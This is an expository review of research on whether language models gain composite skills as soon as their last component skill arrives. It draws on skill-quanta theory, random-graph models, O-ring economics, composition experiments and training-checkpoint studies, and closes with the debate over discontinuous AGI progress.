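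Under the scaling laws they used, making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves this loss. After one tenfold increase, the model therefore handles pairs of skills as well as it previously handled single skills. After two increases it handles groups of four that well, and after three, groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ ordered groups of eight, far too many for the training data to cover, so the model must handle combinations it has never seen.

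Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence". No component arrives last, because competence at all the skills rises together. Their guarantee is deliberately cautious, since it counts a mistake on a text against every skill the text uses, even if only one was at fault. They assume that texts draw on random combinations of skills and that the loss reflects mistakes in understanding. We can't use the theory to determine whether a particular combination depends on one unusually difficult skill.

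### Skill quanta

The skill-quantum model fits the last-component claim much better. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to explain how smooth overall progress could come from sudden gains. In this model, a network's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. The network learns the most frequently used quanta first.

Suppose the $k$th most common quantum accounts for a share of uses proportional to $k^{-1.5}$. A network with the first 100 quanta then lacks the quantum needed in 7.6% of uses, and one with the first 10,000 lacks it in 0.8%. Learning the 101st improves average performance by only 0.04 percentage points, but the network can't do a task that depends on that quantum until it learns it. In general, if the exponent is $1+\alpha$, the share of uses for which a network with $n$ quanta lacks the one needed falls roughly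 as $n^{-\alpha}$, a smooth power law like those researchers observe.

If a composite task needs quanta 10, 200 and 5,000, the network can do it only once it has learned quantum 5,000. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original model assumes that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. Quantum 5,000 would then take 125 times as long as quantum 200, and the composite would be missing only one component for more than 99% of the wait. The paper also proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. If it does so at a steady rate, it would take only 25 times as long to reach quantum 5,000 as to reach quantum 200.

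A network may also never learn the last quantum. In a related model described in *Position* (2025), a network learns a skill only if it has enough capacity and the training data include an example. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantum model to limited data and notes that repeated passes over the same text do not supply new rare skills.

Minniti and colleagues extended the model to quanta that build on one another. When they trained a network on 64 separate parity tasks, the loss on each task fell suddenly, but the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. They then combined parities in pairs. The answer to a combined task is 0 if both parities are 1, and 1 otherwise. Before the network learns either parity, it can reach 75% accuracy by always answering 1, and its lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits. Learning one parity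 reduces that loss to 0.5 bits but leaves the best possible accuracy at 75%. Learning both allows perfect accuracy.

In the experiment, the loss on one such task levelled off near 0.5 bits after the network learned one parity, then fell sharply when it learned the other. The last component accounts for all the improvement in the best possible accuracy, but 62% of the improvement in loss.

### Steep curves without a last component

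Learning can also accelerate when each new skill makes others easier to learn. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) models a learner that can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill in the text, so each skill it learns makes more texts useful.

Suppose there are a very large number of skills, and texts use five of them on average. By their equations, a learner with 2.4 training texts per skill learns only 18% of the skills and understands fewer than 2% of new texts. With 2.5 texts per skill, it learns over 99.99% of the skills and understands almost every text. The increase of about 4% in the data starts a cascade through most of the skills. Supplying one particular skill in advance would usually make little difference, because no single skill is the missing component.

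In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) treat an edge between two skills as the ability to combine them. A pair gains an edge once its skills have occurred together often enough in the training data and the model has the more basic skills that both require. Nayak and Varshney assume that if a model can combine A with B and B with C, it can also combine A with C. A task is then possible when paths connect all the skills it needs.

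In a simplified version with random edges, a task that needs five given skills becomes possible when all five lie in the largest component. For a large number of skills, the probability of this is close to 0 when each skill has one edge on average, 32% at two edges and 74% at three. With 1,000 skills and an average of three edges each, about 50 skills are still isolated, but most tasks that need five skills are already possible. A task that needs all 1,000 becomes possible only when the last isolated vertex gains an edge. The probability for five skills rises steeply when a large connected component forms, which happens much earlier.

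*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extended this approach to models that reason step by step before answering. It treats reasoning as a search through a graph of skills the model has already learned. More reasoning can then suddenly improve performance even when making the model larger no longer helps, so a composite skill can appear without the model learning any new component.

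### Weak links in economics

Economists studied similar models long before the debate about language models. In 1993 Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory of production, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output is proportional to the product of the qualities of all the tasks, so one badly performed task can ruin the value of the others.

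In this model, improving a weak task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. If nine tasks have quality 0.95, raising the tenth by 0.1 adds 0.063 to the product. If the nine have quality 0.5, it adds only 0.0002. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to work on a missing component when it is the only one left. Nothing in the random graph process corresponds to this incentive.

Charles Jones and other economists have used softer versions, in which strong tasks can partly make up for weak ones. For example, suppose output is the harmonic mean of productivity in ten tasks, each of which starts at 1. If AI makes nine of the tasks 100 times as productive, output rises only to 9.2. Output cannot exceed ten times the productivity of the remaining task, however productive the other nine become. Once those nine are far more productive than the remaining task, output grows roughly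 in proportion to that task's productivity, so it jumps only if that productivity jumps.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied Kremer's model to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. When a machine takes over some tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Suppose a worker splits a day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. The product of the two qualities is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If a machine takes over one task and does it with quality 0.3, that task is done worse than before, but the worker can spend the whole day on the other and do it with quality 1. The product rises to 0.3. A business can therefore benefit from AI before the AI has every component skill, because people can supply the ones it lacks.

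## Training experiments: does supplying the missing component produce the composite skill?

If a model lacks exactly one component of a composite skill, the last-component claim predicts that supplying the component will produce the skill. Researchers can test this by changing the training data or the model itself.

In an early example, Okawa and colleagues trained an image generator that could draw small blue triangles only once it had learned to change colours, so colour looked like the last missing component. To see how much data this component needed, they varied the number of large blue circles in the training images from 0 to 300. The generator needed about 10 of them to learn to change colours.

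In another run, the only small shapes in the training images were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the generator drew small triangles, as if "small" and "triangle" were a single feature. Further training on some of the missing combinations did not fix this. Depending on the combination, the generator either still couldn't control size or lost what it had learned about other features. Okawa and colleagues warned against applying results from such a simple system directly to large models, but later experiments on language models found similar problems.

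### Supplying an attention pattern

The best evidence for the claim comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. These copies, called checkpoints, let researchers see when a model gained an ability. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values.

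In one task, the model sees a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 steps of training. Probability is a graded measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

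The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which are the weights that each of its many attention heads gives to earlier tokens when drawing information from them. To repeat a string, the model needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the matching place in the first copy.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns were the missing component by patching them into the checkpoint just before the jump. They recorded the later checkpoint's attention patterns on an example, then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same example with some of its patterns replaced by the recorded ones and everything else unchanged. In their plots, replacing the patterns of 16 heads closes most of the gap between the two checkpoints. They got similar results when the model had to complete a word it had seen earlier, continue a numbered list, or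 work out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient.

So the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else it needed, much as a graph with one isolated vertex needs only one more edge. But the missing piece involved more than one head, because the effect grew as the researchers patched more of them. They also chose the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the right answer on the same example, which makes a large effect more likely. And the patched pattern already points to the right place in that example, which a model with the skill would have to find itself.

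A further check suggests that some of the heads are shared across examples. In seven runs of the largest model, the top 16 heads for two different examples had six in common on average, compared with one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from two heads in one run to ten in another.

The same researchers also trained small networks from scratch on tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one experiment, each output bit was the parity of eight of the 16 input bits, and a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. It still had to learn to compute parities, but that was easy once it attended to the right bits.

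In a second task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, networks again made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the attention bias they began to improve after about 100. In both tasks, supplying one component quickly led to the composite skill. But these tasks were designed to have one hard component, and it is less clear whether the skills of a large AI system are like that.

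### Skills that work alone but fail together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) starts from skills that already work separately. Each skill is a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers placed before the input that makes an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation. One block shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328.

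The researchers trained six such blocks for each of four base models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and did this three times in total, using different examples each time. Of the 72 blocks, 70 would pass a competence test on their own. They then tested 27 ordered pairs on 300 strings each. They also ran a version with three models where the skills were editing a name or a total in a record.

Average accuracy was at most 7.6% for every model and task when both blocks came before the input in a single run. It was between 88.2% and 100% when the model ran twice, with the second block applied to the output of the first run. The product model predicts that two skills that are each 99% reliable will succeed together 98% of the time. All 27 digit pairs scored significantly below their predicted product on every base model.

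To test whether training could make the skills work together, the researchers retrained each block alongside other learned blocks on two of the models, then paired it with a different block. The table gives median accuracy when both blocks run together.

| Partner in the test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| The block used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
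| A block for an operation left out of training | 0% | 0% |

Every retrained block and every new block for the same operation was at least 90% accurate on its own. So two blocks can do the same job equally well alone even when only one of them works with a given partner, and testing each component separately would miss the difference.

However, soft prompts are fragile, which limits what we can conclude about skills that a model learns in the ordinary way. Leaving 20 empty positions between a block and the digits made the skill almost disappear in 63 of 66 cases. Retraining the blocks to tolerate inserted material made them sturdier, but the median accuracy of pairs on the smallest model was still only 0.3%. The same blocks had a median accuracy of 100% when paired with operations that the base model already knew and that had appeared in the blocks' training. The experiments did not let the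 models reason step by step before answering, which might have helped in the same way as a second run.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) reported that independently learned blocks could combine without further training. When the later study repeated that experiment on the same base model, accuracy was about 13% in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other. Averaging over both orders can therefore make a combination look fairly successful even when one order usually fails.

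### Recognising the combination

In the soft-prompt experiments, the researchers told the model which skills to use and in what order, whereas Liu and colleagues had models work this out from examples in the prompt. They tested 12 open models on nine composite tasks. In one task, a symbol before two words means "replace each word with its opposite" and a symbol after them means "swap the words". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

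The prompt contained examples of each simple task and a few of the composite one. Adding more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered accuracy on the composite tasks. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

In their wrong answers, the models often performed only one of the two operations, and adding examples of one operation made them more likely to perform that one alone. They seemed to fail because they matched the question to whichever examples looked similar, without recognising that it required both operations.

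Liu and colleagues then added the intermediate result to each composite example. This helped some models, but others matched a skill to the wrong step. For example, a model might correctly find the opposites in the first step, then find opposites again while swapping the words in the second.

Labelling every example with the step it illustrated raised accuracy further. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy was 64% with the original examples, 67% with intermediate results, and 73% with both intermediate results and labels. Adding labels to the intermediate results improved accuracy for 11 of the 12 models. The labels showed the models where each operation belonged but taught them no new operation, so part of the original failure must have come from not knowing how the skills fitted together.

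This experiment changes the prompt, not the training. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current systems may recognise such simple combinations without labels. The experiment is still useful because it separates having a skill from knowing when to use it.

### Training on the parts or on the whole

Training experiments can supply a component more permanently. In an extreme case, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained small models on single facts, with no questions that required chaining two of them. The models were nearly perfect on their training data but scored zero on such questions.

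Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, came close to testing the last-component claim directly. Each of their tasks applies a sequence of functions, drawn from a set of 24, to a string. A model first learned from worked solutions to three-step problems. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, leaving out every problem that used any of eight functions.

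They then put the missing functions back, either as single-step problems or inside longer ones. Single-step practice did not carry over well to deeper problems that used the same functions, but practice inside longer problems restored much of the lost performance. These results come from two runs with different random seeds. The worked solutions had already exposed the model to all eight functions, so the experiment shows what happens when a component is weak, not when it is missing.

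Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 4.8% of four-step problems with combinations it had not seen. It solved 14.8% after 300 training steps on single functions, and 42.6% after 300 training steps on three-step problems.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with operations on data structures, such as inserting or deleting a list item. They trained one version of each model on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, with three training runs, and they repeated part of the experiment on two models from other families. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

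Some of this gap may come from accumulated errors. For 30 operations, about the length of the longest tests, the product model predicts 74% success if each operation is 99% reliable, but only 4% if each is 90% reliable. A model that can combine the components perfectly can therefore still score low on long sequences because the components are not reliable enough. He and colleagues offer accumulated error as part of the explanation, and also point out that sequences produce intermediate states that practice on single operations may never cover.

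*OMEGA* (2025) is less open to that objection because its composite problems need only two skills. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but they almost never generalised to problems that needed both.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, with three runs. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included some two-part chains, but not at all if it had included only the separate problems. Lifan Yuan and colleagues had found in 2025 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to compose skills it already had, and Krishnamurthy and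 colleagues acknowledge that the two results are in tension.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. In the theory of Kong and colleagues, it can strengthen a useful step only if the model already takes that step some of the time. A model that occasionally combines two skills by chance could then learn to do so reliably, but one that never combines them would have nothing to learn from. The outcome would depend on the starting model as well as on whether it has all the components.

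Models seem to need less training on a composite skill if they learn its components first. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the component skills could learn the composite from less than 10% of the composite training data. This supports a weaker version of the claim, in which a model acquires the composite skill soon after its last component but still needs some training on the composite itself.

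### Is combining a component too?

A defender of the last-component claim can reply that the models in these experiments still lacked one component, the ability to combine the others. Kong and colleagues build this into their account by counting "routing", which determines which earlier results each step uses, as a component alongside skills. When they removed one kind of routing from the reinforcement learning, the model did worse on new problems that needed it. Adding back simpler problems with that routing largely reversed the decline, as practice inside longer problems had done for the missing functions.

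The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim impossible to test if we conclude from every failure that the ability to combine was missing and from every success that it was present. In the extreme case, "the ability to combine these skills in this way" is just another name for the composite skill, and the claim is true by definition.

To keep the claim testable, we have to define the combining skill in advance and measure it on something other than the composite we want to predict. If combining is a general skill, a model that learns it with some components should also use it with others.

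Within one kind of task, models can often learn to combine familiar parts in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers in an arithmetic expression. After reinforcement learning, the models could reuse familiar parts in expressions whose structure they had not seen, although they still had trouble with some structures. Kong and colleagues' models also solved many new combinations, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models went from two-part chains to chains of up to five parts.

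The ability to combine skills transfers much less between different kinds of task. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that define endings for made-up words. One ending might mean "big" and another "many". The model sees three of the four possible combinations of two features and must produce the fourth on a new word. It can apply the definitions, or copy the ending from the most similar example and get the answer wrong.

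They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that usually preferred the copied answer, and replaced 3% of its training text with documents that define such endings and then ask about them. Before this, the model gave the copied answer 82% of the probability it split between the copied and correct answers. After 50 million tokens, this share was close to zero and the model wrote the correct word 56% of the time. By the end of training, it was nearly always correct.

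Two other interventions did not have this effect. The model kept copying after training on a billion tokens that included natural passages with definitions. The second intervention, in a smaller version of the model, penalised the attention heads that favoured copying. Those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct word, because it also needed practice in applying the definitions.

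However, that practice did not produce a general ability to combine skills. Yang and colleagues gave similar training to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five became nearly perfect at the word-ending task, but none showed a reliable gain on other tests of composition, and two got worse on one of those tests. Other exercises had models follow definitions adapted from real documents. These raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy at sorting questions into categories with made-up names by 17.6 percentage points but did not change its performance on word endings.

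*When Skills Fail to Compose* reports an even narrower test. The researchers retrained a skill in one 0.5-billion-parameter model to work after several other skills, then tested it after a skill they had left out of the retraining. Average accuracy was 90.4% after the skills used in retraining and 10.4% after the one left out, compared with 5.7% before any retraining. The model usually failed at the new combination even though it had both component skills and could combine one of them with other skills.

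A defender of the claim could say that each ordered pair of skills needs its own combining skill. Six skills form 30 ordered pairs and 24 skills form 552, so most of the components would be links between skills. The last missing component could be one of these links, like the single edge between the two cliques. The claim could still be true in this form, but we would have to test the links a composite skill needs before we could use the claim to predict when that skill will arrive.

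## Measurements on language models: when composite skills appear relative to their components

The experiments in the previous section changed a model's training or its prompt. Researchers can also record which skills a model has at successive checkpoints of its ordinary training. If the last-component claim is right, a composite skill should appear when the last of its components does.

### The order in which skills appear

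*What do Language Models Learn and When?* provides the most direct evidence. It tests nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks. Most of the composite tasks chain simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming the gerund and putting it in capitals. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. A task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold, 80% in the main analysis.

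Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, then capitalizing letters, changing word forms, and translating. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 over 45 pairs, which include a tenth model.

This agreement depends on using the same threshold for every model. When the researchers set the threshold at half of each model's best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its best score early while still doing the task badly. The fixed threshold may also slightly inflate the agreement, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place.

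A stable order of learning differs from the random graph process, where every vertex is equally likely to be the last one isolated. If one model learns translation after capitals, another probably will too, so developers may be able to predict which component of a composite skill will be learned last.

However, the order could be stable only because some tasks are harder than others. Comparing each composite task with its own components is a better test. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite appeared no earlier than either component. It appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. If a composite's timing were unrelated to that of its two components, it would come last only about a third of the time. So composites tend not to appear before their components, but there are many exceptions.

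All three cases where the composite skill appeared before both components involved giving a first letter. A shortcut may explain them. A model asked to translate "hello" into Spanish and give the first letter can answer "h" without knowing "hola", because the English word starts with the same letter.

Scores on composites that reversed a word, such as turning "run" into "gninnur", usually stayed near zero throughout training. The models could form the gerund but may have been bad at reversal. Reversing a word is harder for language models because they process text in tokens that often contain several letters.

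### What the checkpoints can resolve

The study reports the order in which skills appeared but not the delay between the last component and the composite. Its checkpoints were too far apart to measure a short delay. The researchers took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. For the Pythia models, which trained on 300 billion tokens, the spacing would be about 15 billion tokens, or 7,000 training steps.

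A hitting-time theorem is about a single step, while checkpoints are many steps apart, so two skills first appearing at the same checkpoint is much weaker evidence that they arrived together. Suppose a composite skill always arrives 5 billion tokens after its last component and the checkpoints are 50 billion tokens apart. The two would first appear at the same checkpoint 90% of the time, and 20% of the time if the delay were 40 billion tokens. The share of ties over many tasks could therefore give a rough estimate of the delay, but the figure of 54 out of 76 combines ties with later arrivals.

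The threshold can also make a composite skill seem delayed when it isn't. Suppose a model gets capitals right 90% of the time, and its accuracy on gerunds is 72%, 82% and 92% at three successive checkpoints. If errors on the two skills are independent and the model doesn't have to learn how to combine them, its composite accuracy is 65%, 74% and 83%. Gerunds pass the 80% threshold at the second checkpoint and the composite passes it at the third, so the composite seems to arrive up to 50 billion tokens late.

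The tests also differ in length, which creates another bias. The study tests capitalization on 26 letters but answers such as "RUNNING" on 178 words. By my rough calculation below, a short test is much easier to pass by luck.

A model whose true accuracy is 75% on both tests would score above 80% about a third of the time on the short test, but only about 6% of the time on the long one. Because the study records the first checkpoint above the threshold, simple skills with short tests can appear to arrive earlier than they do.

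The researchers also tried to predict each composite's accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks that the model represents similarly internally. The average error was about 11 percentage points when they could use both simple and composite tasks, and 24 points when they could use only simple ones. The error rose for all nine models. Most of the predicted curves still had roughly the right shape, so simple tasks were more useful for predicting when a composite would improve than how high its accuracy would be. The researchers attribute this to a "composition bottleneck" that the simple tasks do not capture, but the product model could give a similar result without one.

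### One composite skill through training

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows a single composite skill in more detail, in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The skill, using labelled examples in a prompt, has three parts: the model must copy a label that the prompt repeats, withhold a label when none repeats, and retrieve labels by class.

From the first checkpoint onward, the model could copy repeated labels. The table shows when it learned to withhold them, based on 30 prompts in which no label repeats.

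| Training steps | Training tokens | Prompts where the model still gave a label |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 63% |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | 73% |
| 150,000 | 315 billion | 60% |
| 400,000 | 839 billion | 13% |
| 900,000 | 1.9 trillion | 3% |
| 1,900,000 | 4 trillion | 17% |

The second component therefore arrived somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The drop could have taken up to 250,000 steps, though it looks sudden in the table. The third component never arrived, and the model never learned the whole task, although it had the other two components for more than 3 trillion tokens. This result fits with every component being necessary, but we can't tell from it whether the composite would have appeared as soon as the third component did.

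### Models that have both components

Finished models provide a better test of whether having the component skills is enough. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested pairs of steps, such as naming a book's author and then giving that author's birth year. Among the examples where a model got both steps right separately, they counted how often it failed to go straight from the book to the year.

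| Model | Failures when both steps were right |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |

The product model can't easily explain these failures, because the language model had done both steps correctly on the same example. Across 18 tasks, there was no correlation between how often the 3-billion-parameter Llama model got both steps right and how often it also got the composite right. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, similarly found that models could get 97% of the single facts right and still fail to chain them.

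The failures became less common as models grew, though the improvement was smaller at larger sizes. This pattern does not suggest that the ability to combine facts appears suddenly at a particular size.

Models that reason before answering did better. The failure rate was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Among OpenAI's models, it was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. A model that writes down the author's name before looking for the year can use its two skills one at a time, much as in the second run of the soft-prompt experiments. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may fail less often.

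Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined the internal processing of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions it answered correctly. They detected the English opposite at an intermediate stage when the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, but found no sign of the director's name when it gave the birth year of a film's director. The model may have learned to go directly from the film to the year. If so, knowing who directed the film was not a component of the skill, although the task's design suggests it was.

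Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, ran a similar test on harder mathematics problems, using six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. A stronger model divided each of 354 problems into intermediate steps. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the tested model could solve every step separately but never solved the whole problem in eight attempts, even when given the answers to those steps. Excluding apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

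These percentages do not apply to mathematics problems in general, because the researchers chose problems that one 8-billion-parameter model had failed despite solving the steps. Some of the lists also left out a step that the solution needed, so a missing component may have caused some of the failures. But in other cases the model clearly failed to combine the steps. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem eight times even when given the answers to both steps. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

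### Finding the step that fails

In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) looked for where models fail by giving them the answer to the first step of a problem, then the answers to the first two steps, and so on until the models solved it.

In one example from An and colleagues, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The steps are 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. If a model still fails when told that she uses seven eggs but succeeds when told that nine are left, the subtraction seems to be the problem. An and colleagues define a model's bottleneck as the steps whose answers it must be given to solve the problem.

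They tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The table lists the most common bottlenecks and how many problems each affected, given as a range across the models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without help | Most common bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Hard (difficult mathematics) | 25–46% | translating word problems (41–63); combinatorial reasoning (20–29); multi-step reasoning (17–29) |
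| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78–94% | using unit rates (7–35); extracting quantities (10–22); keeping track of quantities (7–21) |
| ToT Arithmetic (dates and times) | 18–46% | finding overlapping times and counting time slots (49–66); reading dates and times (30–59) |

On Math-Hard, translating word problems was about twice as common a bottleneck as any other. On GSM8K, no single skill stood out. On ToT Arithmetic, the most common bottleneck was a pair of skills. One model solved 44% of these problems when given the answers to both steps, compared with 22% when given only the answer to the first.

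Even on Math-Hard, the leading bottleneck, translating word problems, accounts for only a small share of the failures. Each model got at least 414 of the 773 problems wrong, and translation alone was the bottleneck in at most 63 of its failures, or about 15%. A model that translated perfectly would therefore still fail most of the problems it fails now.

The method may also exaggerate the importance of early steps. Because the answers are given in order, every bottleneck includes the first step, even if only a later answer made the difference. Rewording a problem can also help models solve it. When An and colleagues replaced the answers with uninformative placeholders, models solved about 12% of the problems they had failed alone but solved with help.

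The separate tests of each skill are hard to interpret because a low score does not always mean that the model lacks the skill. On GSM8K, models scored only 11–29% at extracting quantities from text, yet they solved 78–94% of the full problems, many of which require that skill. The models must have extracted the quantities well enough to solve those problems, so the separate test was probably measuring something else.

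Models can also differ greatly on the same combination of skills. One set of 61 time problems required two unit conversions, two calculations with durations and an answer in a particular format. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 67% without help and all the rest with help. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 10% without help and failed to solve 59% even when given the answers to every step except the last.

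### After the last component, or with it?

These measurements fit the view that composite skills appear after their last component better than the view that they appear with it. Most composites appeared no earlier than their components, and many finished models could do both steps of a task but not the whole task. The thresholds may account for some of the apparent delay during training, but they can't explain why models failed the whole task on examples where they got both steps right. Neither view fits the 22 cases in which a composite appeared before at least one of its supposed components.

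None of the studies can rule out that some composites arrive at the same step as their last component. Doing so would take much more closely spaced checkpoints, which are feasible for small models. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested models with 254 million parameters on 17 tasks from the same collection, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. This is about every 0.4 billion tokens, more than 100 times finer than a spacing of 50 billion. But their main results are averages over many tasks, which can rise smoothly even if performance on each task improves suddenly.

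With checkpoints this close together, researchers could compare each composite's accuracy with the product of its components' accuracies. If the composite's accuracy followed the product closely, the model would not need to learn anything more after the last component. If it stayed well below the product for billions of tokens, that delay would show how long the model took to learn to combine the skills.

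## The record of deployed AI and other technologies

A driverless car has to do everything a driver does, including staying in lane, noticing cyclists and getting past roadworks. If it is much worse than people at any one of these tasks, it can't safely drive alone. By the time it is good enough at the last of them, it may be far better than people at the others.

### The uneven-skills argument

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists this "uneven skills" argument among eleven reasons to expect sudden progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. AI Impacts, the research group that published the list, studies how AI might develop. It gives the example of driverless cars. If the first cars that can drive alone are already much better than people at noticing bicycles, cycling might suddenly become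 safer when those cars become common. AI that replaces people at many kinds of work could bring similar jumps.

Suppose a task needs ten skills that each double in quality every year and reach human level one year apart. When the tenth does, the first is already 512 times as good as a person's. Similarly, in the random graph process, the average vertex already has many edges when the last isolated vertex gains its first.

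AI Impacts replies that new processes replace old ones all the time, so if replacement often caused large jumps, such jumps should be more common than they are. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. The count excludes cases where a measure first rises from zero, because that happens once for every new kind of thing.

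The argument also assumes that a machine must replace a person all at once, but people can use a partial system long before it can work alone. Drivers already navigate by computer, so driverless cars won't suddenly make navigation better. The same applies to the bicycle example, because many cars with human drivers now brake automatically for cyclists.

AI Impacts concedes that people can't use every ability a computer has. If a computer can react very quickly but can't drive safely, a person who is steering can't use its speed. Automatic braking is a partial exception because it gives a driver some of that speed, but only for braking.

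It concludes that the two replies succeed, unless researchers have overlooked a pattern of such jumps or there is some special reason to expect one from AGI. It calls the wider question of sudden AI progress open.

AI Impacts illustrates a threshold in value with a hypothetical gun that would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second instead of just under. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. Kremer's O-ring model gives developers a similar reason to work hardest on the last weak component.

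### The case for abrupt arrival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of abrupt arrival. He came very close to the last-component claim in a 2008 essay, which suggested that general intelligence might have a critical threshold at which adding one final part makes a system much more powerful.

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the question at length with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano argues that valuable technology nearly always takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers could leap ahead because the first aeroplanes were worth little, so few people were trying to build them. A large industry like AI should leave fewer such leaps to make.

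Yudkowsky agrees that technology often takes a lot of work but denies that this makes progress smooth. He argues that research teams often gain little from having more than about 50 core members, and that a technology doesn't always have an earlier version that can do much of the same job. His colleague Rob Bensinger adds that the impact of a new technology depends on how it works. Once you know you are in a bookshop, it doesn't matter that most shops sell no books. Similarly, we can infer little about the first AGI's impact from the modest impact of the first telescope.

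Nuclear weapons are their best example. In a chain reaction, each fission sets off $k$ others on average. If $k=0.99$, a single fission leads to an average of about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. If $k=1.01$, the expected number of fissions per generation grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 generations. A 2% change in $k$ therefore makes a large difference even on a graded measure such as the number of fissions.

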